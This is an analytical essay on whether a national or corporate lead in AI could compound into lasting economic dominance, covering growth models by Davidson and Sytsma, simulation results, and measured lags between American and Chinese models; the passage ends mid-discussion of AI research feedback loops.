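Y0 is a country's output at the start, and t is the number of years since then. At every moment, the economy's growth rate is k times its current output. If two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 0.001, the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grow at one steady rate |
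|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 1.5 |

By year 15 the leader is growing at 60% a year and the follower at 10%. The leader's output becomes infinite before year 17, so the formula must break down before then.

The lead in time doesn't grow. The follower reaches an output of 60 after eight years and four months, and it reaches every later level that long after the leader did. The gap in output widens only because the economies add more output over the same period as they grow. Similarly, the identical cars in Kokotajlo's example get further apart on the ramp but stay three seconds apart.

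Once growth stops accelerating, the ratio stops rising too. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, worked out how large the gap becomes if two economies get the same boost from AI but one gets it later:

final gap = e^(B × D)

B is the boost to annual growth once the acceleration is over, and D is the delay in years. Latham-Proença was thinking of poor countries. If the boost is 16 percentage points, a ten-year delay leaves income at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, and nothing in the model closes the gap afterwards.

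The delays between leading AI developers may be much shorter than ten years. With the same boost and a delay of six months, the formula gives a gap of only 8%. For a six-month delay to produce a hundredfold gap, output would have to double about every four weeks. Davidson thinks that might be possible near the limits of technology, but he estimates that just after AGI, physical capital would double about once a year. At that rate, a six-month delay makes the leader about 40% bigger than the follower.

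### What could stop one country outgrowing the rest

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone, but countries trade, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the others carried on, they would start out three times as large and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI. If its share rose as much as he believes Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, it would produce about 70% of world output. With the smaller, threefold rise that seems more likely for Britain, it would reach only about half. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so as a bloc they would not need to raise their share first.

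Stopping trade would also reduce a leader's output, because no country makes everything it needs. For instance, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everybody's output to a third of its previous level. In the example above, a leader that took this loss at the start would need 33 years to get its output back to 60. If it waited until its output was 600, it would recover in a little over three years. So Davidson is right that a leader recovers from a break sooner once growth is fast. But waiting also gives its rivals more years to learn from it.

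A leader with more than half of world output might not have to stop trading. It could threaten to stop, and bargain for terms that let it keep growing faster than the others. Or it could gradually make itself independent and accept slower growth for a while.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than the costs of a break in trade. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, even though the announcement included little more than a graph of how performance improved with more computing power.

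A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to forbid many profitable sales. Suppose an American company sells a new robot to a German one. Both gain from the deal, but Germans also learn something about building robots, which lowers the future American share of world output. The seller loses nothing from this, so it has no reason to refuse, and if it did, a competitor would probably make the sale instead.

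Davidson thinks most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, because most factories and workers are elsewhere. In Germany, for example, workers would follow instructions from American AI systems to make better robots with local machines, and those robots would build the next generation there. American companies might still take most of the profit, especially if only one of them had good enough AI, but the know-how and the factories would be hard to keep in one country.

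How well followers can copy the leader may depend on the AI they have. If they have only human engineers to take apart a machine designed by superhuman AI, the machine may be obsolete before they understand it. If their AI is only slightly worse than the leader's, they could speed up copying about as much as the leader speeds up invention. A follower that can rent the leader's AI is in an even better position.

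The final problem Davidson considers is that the winners might turn on one another. If 100 people control equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after seven rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason not to join the first bloc. However, a country can stop its regions from splitting off, and countries that share an ideology may trust each other enough to take the risk. Plotters also sometimes stage coups together, even though each successful coup makes the next one easier to imagine.

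Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had taken over the American government might also try. Both routes require more than being first to build AGI.

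### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a country that outgrew everyone else might lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology, because the others would eventually reach the same limits. In the Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether the leader could prevent this by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than all the others put together.

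If every country takes space resources in proportion to its output, the shares don't change. A country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the energy. But if countries divide up the solar system while a technological lead gives one of them 90% of world output, that country keeps 90% of the energy even after the others catch up. Space would make the leader more dominant only if there was also an advantage in getting there first, which Davidson leaves open. His argument also assumes that the other countries let this happen, though they would have good reason to object.

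Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to own more than the roughly $400 trillion of machines and factories that everyone else has. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. With one doubling a year, it would need more than eight years. Davidson later came to think the plan more plausible, because the company would be starting after a period of rapid self-improvement in AI software, when its AI would be much better than the first AGI. But that starting point already involves something close to an intelligence explosion.

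### Sytsma's model

Davidson's formula leaves out copying, the part of the argument he is least sure about. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the research organisation RAND, includes copying in its model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer close it. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it concerns income, and the richer side may be unable or unwilling to dominate the other.

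The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centres and the power to run them. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the equations are:

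yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − τ × hardware shortfall

yearly change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The hardware shortfall is the deployment gap minus the hardware gap, or zero if that is negative. When there is a shortfall, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation, because a developer learns only from AI that is running.

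| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself. Copying makes it negative, and AI that speeds up AI research makes it positive. | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
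| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortfall holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | How productive an AI worker is, compared with a human | 1 to 16 times |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | The fraction of ordinary capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |
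| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, as a yearly addition to each gap | 0 to 1 |

A λx of −0.14, for example, means that a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it.

If investors quickly supply the leader with all the ordinary machines and buildings it can use, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If they respond slowly, the income gap takes longer to reach that level, but with ample hardware, the delay cannot stop the lead from widening.

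### Two ways for a lead to widen

Suppose that hardware is ample and that λx and λz are both negative, so each gap would close if left alone. A technology gap of 1 makes the deployment gap grow until the push from better technology, ρ, equals the pull from followers' adoption. That happens when the deployment gap is ρ divided by the size of λz. The extra use then adds β times that amount to the technology gap every year, while copying removes an amount equal to the size of λx. The lead widens if the addition is larger, or in other words if

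βρ > λxλz

A company with better AI gets more users, and it uses what it learns from them to improve its AI further. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, better technology can't spread until there are chips to run it, so ρ and λz no longer matter. The leader instead has to spend its extra income on hardware, run more AI on it and learn from that. The lead then widens if

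βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The μ on the right accounts for hardware raising income, which pays for more hardware. This makes the hardware gap close more slowly than it would with λh alone. Scarce hardware therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower. It slows the leader, but if the leader can afford to build more hardware than anyone else, the shortage also protects its lead.

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several cases. In the scaling wall, copying is fast and use teaches developers little: all three λs are −0.25, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01. In the stable gap, the λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The development flywheel has λs of −0.2, so copying is fairly fast, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. Putting these values into the two conditions gives:

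| Case | βρ | λxλz | Lead with ample hardware | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Lead with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Shrinks | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Widens | 0.01 | 0.015 | Shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Widens | 0.09 | 0.02 | Widens |

The technology gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. If hardware were ample, the gap would eventually double about every five years. Under scarcity it shrinks, but takes about 32 years to halve, so it looks almost constant over the 20 years that Sytsma simulated.

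The gap is also only narrowly stable. If μ rose from 0.05 to 0.065, the lead would start to widen even with scarce hardware. Sytsma varied the main parameters by 20% in either direction and found almost no change in the outcomes, but this 30% increase is outside the range he tested. A government might cause it by putting a good deal more of its income into data centres.

### What the 4,000 simulations found

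Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges above. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was fast in half of the runs and slow in the other half.

The lead eventually disappeared in 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In about half of all runs, the leader was at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the lead was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which most people wouldn't call dominance.

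Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. At the top of the range, a two-year head start makes the leader's technology about seven times as good before any feedback adds to it.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that technology reinforced itself. Another 80 runs reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produced such a gap alone because wider use soon leads to a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment becomes the main driver.

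These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. The other two λs are always negative in the simulations, so whenever λx is positive, the lead widens whatever the other values are. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore had self-reinforcing technology by construction and could not converge, so the results don't show how likely self-reinforcement is.

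The simulations are more useful for comparing outcomes with and without self-reinforcement. The gap reached a hundredfold in about 78% of the runs with self-reinforcement (a positive λx) and in 5 to 6% of the others. Reweighting the runs to give self-reinforcement a one in ten chance lowers the overall chance of a hundredfold gap from 51%, under Sytsma's sampling, to about 13%. The 13% figure also depends on how strong self-reinforcement is when it occurs.

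Sytsma's upper limit for λx is partly a guess. He assumed that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up would escape copying. If only a tenth escaped, the limit would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5. (How strongly AI can really speed up AI research is a separate debate.)

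Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for β and ρ have no empirical basis. The ranges also favor a widening lead. When λx and λz are both negative, their product is at most 0.108, and the product of β and ρ, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, exceeds that about 65% of the time. So ample hardware would usually let the lead widen even if copying were as fast as the model allows. Smaller values of β and ρ might be just as reasonable, and would produce more convergence.

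### If people still matter, or copying gets easier

The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. That fits the definition of AGI, but it leaves out what might be the most important limit on a leader's growth. If people still have to do some of the work, a country with ten times as many AIs may produce far less than ten times as much. Sytsma also derives a version in which AI replaces people only imperfectly. He finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but extra AI adds less to income as long as human work matters.

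In Latham-Proença's calculations, full automation raises growth from 2 to 18% a year, and a ten-year delay leads to the fivefold gap. If AI takes over only three-quarters of the work that people do now, growth reaches about 12% and the gap is 2.7-fold. If it takes over half, growth reaches about 8% and the gap is 1.8-fold. The last quarter of human work matters a great deal because it holds back everything that depends on it.

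Sytsma's model also assumes that λx, λz and λh stay the same however large the gaps become. In practice, a country that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catch-up sped up as the gap grew, fewer combinations of values would lead to divergence, and the lead would level off at a very large but finite size. With the flywheel values and scarce hardware, the lead would stop widening only once λx had fallen from −0.2 to −0.9, which would make copying four and a half times as fast.

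The model's other omissions could favour either side. It has only two blocs, so it leaves out third countries that could sell chips to the follower or join it against the leader. It also leaves out the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI or attracts the follower's best researchers. Finally, it doesn't include weapons, and even a leader with a hundred times the follower's income might still be unable to risk a nuclear attack.

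### How long a follower has to respond

A lead that compounds slowly gives the other side time to react. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of data centres. In its strongest version, it prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the runs with it. The other policy uses technical standards and limits on government purchases to keep the leader's AI out of foreign markets. It worked in at most 19% of the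 runs without self-reinforcing technology and 1% of the runs with it.

The difference makes sense, because chip controls break the link between income and hardware. But if better AI directly speeds up the next improvement, the leader can keep pulling ahead without that link. Only about 80 runs had no self-reinforcement, so the exact percentages for them are unreliable.

Sytsma concludes from these tests that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it began early enough. The conclusion fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while tripling the policy's strength raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

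It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's supply of chips. The follower would have to control something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines, or persuade a country with that control to use it. The leader would have had years to prepare for a cutoff, and could use the same policies against the follower.

A country could gain a compounding lead without having the best AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model seemed to match American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. R1's performance suggested that followers could catch up in technology, but they could still fall behind in using AI and in the hardware to run it. China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, so it could in principle gain a compounding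 lead with models slightly worse than America's.

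## Are leads in AI growing or shrinking today?

Nobody can yet measure most of the quantities in Sytsma's model, but researchers can measure how far ahead the leaders are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times from then until June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4 was that of OpenAI's o1, at just over three months.

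These are changes of model, though, and companies often beat their own records. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and o3-pro replaced o3. A company that beat its own record every seven weeks would be pulling ahead of the others, yet by this count it would look as if nobody could hold a lead. Still, the top place does move between companies. Google took it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later.

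The lead hasn't moved between countries. Epoch AI found that American companies built every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and American models also ranked first in its scores for the first five months of 2026.

### How far behind the followers are

Most of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a fair guide to how far China lags behind the United States.

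To measure how far open models lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open model released by then and finds the last date on which no model in the world was better. The lag is the time since that date. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Closed models had first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. The lag then grew by a day every day until somebody released a better open model.

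Open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up slightly from three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. But the method favors open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts an open model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The gap in points implies a similar lag. It averaged 8 points, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the leaders need about seven months to gain 8 points. Because these methods differ by two or three months, a rise of one month doesn't prove that the lag is growing.

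Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. In August 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) still put China about a year behind.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computers. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open models with closed ones that did equally well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has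 only a few such simulations. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

So open models' lag behind closed models in hacking has narrowed. However, the models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, when the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. If open models take longer to match those jumps, the lag will grow again.

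In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A few months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a much smaller lag, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

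| Source | Followers | Lag | Earlier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | 14 months at the widest |
| AISI | Open models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months (2025) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
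| yaroslavvb | Open models, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months | nearly 10 months (December 2024) |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, five on AISI's short tasks and eight in CAISI's assessment. One likely reason is that developers prepare their models for well-known tests, so the smaller lags probably understate how far behind the followers are. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

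### Has China caught up?

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute think tank wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

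*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, then put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). This is more a forecast than a measurement, but it shows how fast the mood can change while the measured lag stays at about half a year.

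The gap between US and Chinese AI looks even smaller in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at about 3% in October. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that AI is no longer winner-takes-all if the top model's lead over the others really has shrunk from 26% to 6% on Epoch's index.

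But a gap expressed as a percentage of a score on Epoch's index means very little, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. The 8-point gap between open and closed models is about 5% of the top score of 158. Epoch AI set GPT-5's score at 150, and if it had chosen 50 instead, the same gap would be 14% of the top score. Tests with a maximum score can't separate models that are all close to it. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, for example, both get about 99% on hard school mathematics.

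Months are a better measure, but they can also be misleading. Mowshowitz says Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI puts the pace of progress at 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. At that pace, a seven-month lag would be a gap of 3.5 points. At the current pace of 14 points a year, it is about 8 points. A follower can therefore halve its lag in months without getting any closer in capability, which may be roughly what has happened since 2024.

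DeLong may still be right about the market. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 $11.91 and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba $4.08. For a job like this, the leader's extra ability is worth nothing to the customer. Ben Cera, who runs a start-up in San Francisco, cut his AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of the work to a Chinese model. But he said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, so quality still matters to him.

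### How followers keep up

Leaders often publish their methods. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used Google's published design for language models to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek later built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's open Llama models, and that Meta reportedly assigned engineers to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1, competitors learn from its products that an idea works. DeepSeek had a rival to o1 ready four months later.

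Distillation is harder to stop. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, and Anthropic has an interest in making them. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, but it could have learned that from ChatGPT text on the internet. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but nobody has proved it.

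Researchers take what they know to their next employer. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. China also has plenty of its own talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more and more of them stay to work.

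Followers also get more for their money, because hardware gets cheaper and they can use efficiency improvements that the leaders have already discovered. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later and scored slightly higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have been unusually wasteful. But a company willing to wait a few months still needs far less computation when the comparison is with OpenAI's GPT-5, which outscored both models and used about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5.

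ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. The second figure has to be a guess, but if it is about right, imitation halves the lag, and faster progress by American companies speeds up Chinese ones too.

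Copying can keep Chinese companies close behind American ones without helping them overtake, because a Chinese company that took the lead would have nobody left to copy. This may be why Chinese models have stayed within about a year of the best American ones since 2024 without taking the top place on Epoch's index. Kimi K3's success at front-end coding suggests that they can take the lead in particular fields.

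### Money and chips

Leads in hardware and money are much larger than leads in models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Giving models away makes it hard to earn much from them. Z.ai, which made the best open model of June 2026, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, though CAISI notes that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022.

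American companies also spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of it goes into data centres for AI. China's 2024 fund for strengthening its chip industry holds $47.5 billion, according to Werner. The reinvestment loop in Sytsma's model, in which revenue pays for more computing power, is the best reason to think that today's small leads could grow.

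The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with ASML's machines. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in this kind of technology can last for decades, because they depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody can write down.

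So far, though, the advantage in computing power has produced a surprisingly small lead. If each further year of progress requires four times as much computing power, a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of two years, but the measured lead is about six months. Copying explains part of the difference. Another part arises because American computing power is divided among several companies and mostly serves their customers, so no company can put all of it into one model.

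Computing power might matter more once AI does much of the world's work. If China matched America's model just six months later but had a sixteenth of the computing power, it could run only a sixteenth as many copies.

The United States and China each have several companies competing in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a leading open model between April and July 2026. China therefore doesn't depend on any one company, but its developers have to share the country's limited supply of chips.

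### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, because leading companies don't always release their best models. They may hold models back for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep an advantage. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest cyber features to a small group of testers.

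CAISI's tests suggest how much counting restricted models can change the size of a lead. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 38%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, scored 57%. Including the restricted model more than doubles Anthropic's lead over Z.ai, from 17 to 36 percentage points. On another hacking test, however, the public GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview.

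A delay before release makes a lead look shorter than it is. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a rival matches it in October, the rival looks three months behind but is really nine months behind. The delay may also protect the lead, because a rival can't train on the answers of a model it can't access. ChinaTalk suggests that if Chinese companies gain about six months of progress by following American companies, and the American companies held each model back for an extra six months, the true gap might hardly change.

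A company can hide only a limited lead, because it needs customers to pay for its data centres, and a competitor will sell them something better if it waits too long. Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well, and AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A hidden lead of some months is therefore quite likely, but one of years is hard to believe. A few months could still matter if a company's secret model was speeding up its research.

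### Do the United States and China want the same prize?

A lead matters most if both sides want the same thing and only one can have it. American officials often talk as if AI were such a contest. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite share its makers' goals. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counted.

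In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer beyond a bigger lead, so it is unclear what they would count as winning. People usually think this way about ordinary competition, where a bigger lead is always better.

China's government has put more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI in industry, science, public services and much else, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This emphasis on use is close to what Ding would recommend to a country that wanted to become powerful. China could meet these targets without building AGI or having the best model, so it could come second at the frontier and still get most of what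 it has said it wants. But in 2017 the government also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Some Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said in interviews that this is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI his company's primary objective in February 2025 and spoke that September of going on to superintelligence. Alibaba promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, far less than its American competitors spend. These companies might lead the government to adopt the same goal, especially if their models begin to look militarily important.

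Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing, partly because neither China nor the United States behaves as if it were in a nuclear arms race. There is much less secrecy, and the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected a rival to win permanent dominance would be unlikely to sell it the chips it needs. Chinese companies' practice of giving away their best models also suggests that the countries aren't in such a race, though followers have less to lose from openness than leaders do. Rendall and colleagues note that they are judging only what China says and does in public.

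They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote in a 2026 book chapter that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues claim that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, citing, among other works, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors on technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Companies do benefit from talk of a race when it brings them lighter regulation, which is a good reason to distrust their account of China's intentions but isn't evidence of what those intentions are.

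After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI as well as the channel for incidents. Axios reported that the Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The different names fit the idea that China is thinking about AI more broadly, though names are weak evidence. The governments planned their next exchange for no later than November. In mid-October, El Financiero reported no sign that either government was willing to slow down, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown.

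## Why is it uncertain which kind of technology AI will be?

China's AI companies have stayed about half a year behind America's. That lag hardly matters if AI develops as electricity did, but it could be decisive if AI develops as Bostrom feared. Nobody can rule out either possibility, mainly because nobody knows whether AI can accelerate its own development. It is also unclear how fast the rest of the economy will adopt AI and which earlier technologies it resembles.

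### Can AI research feed on itself?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback with a toy model. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows how to run the AI on half the computing power, so the same chips now run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers, because the easy ideas are gone. If the number of papers triples each time, the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the number grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in six weeks, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In the model, the company then has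 infinitely many AI researchers eight months after the start.

Research gets harder in both versions. What matters is whether the work grows faster than the workforce. A single number, r, captures this: it is the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. (Software here means everything except the chips, such as algorithms, training methods and data.) Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many AIs share the work. The length of each doubling, as a multiple of the one before, is therefore

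2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows.

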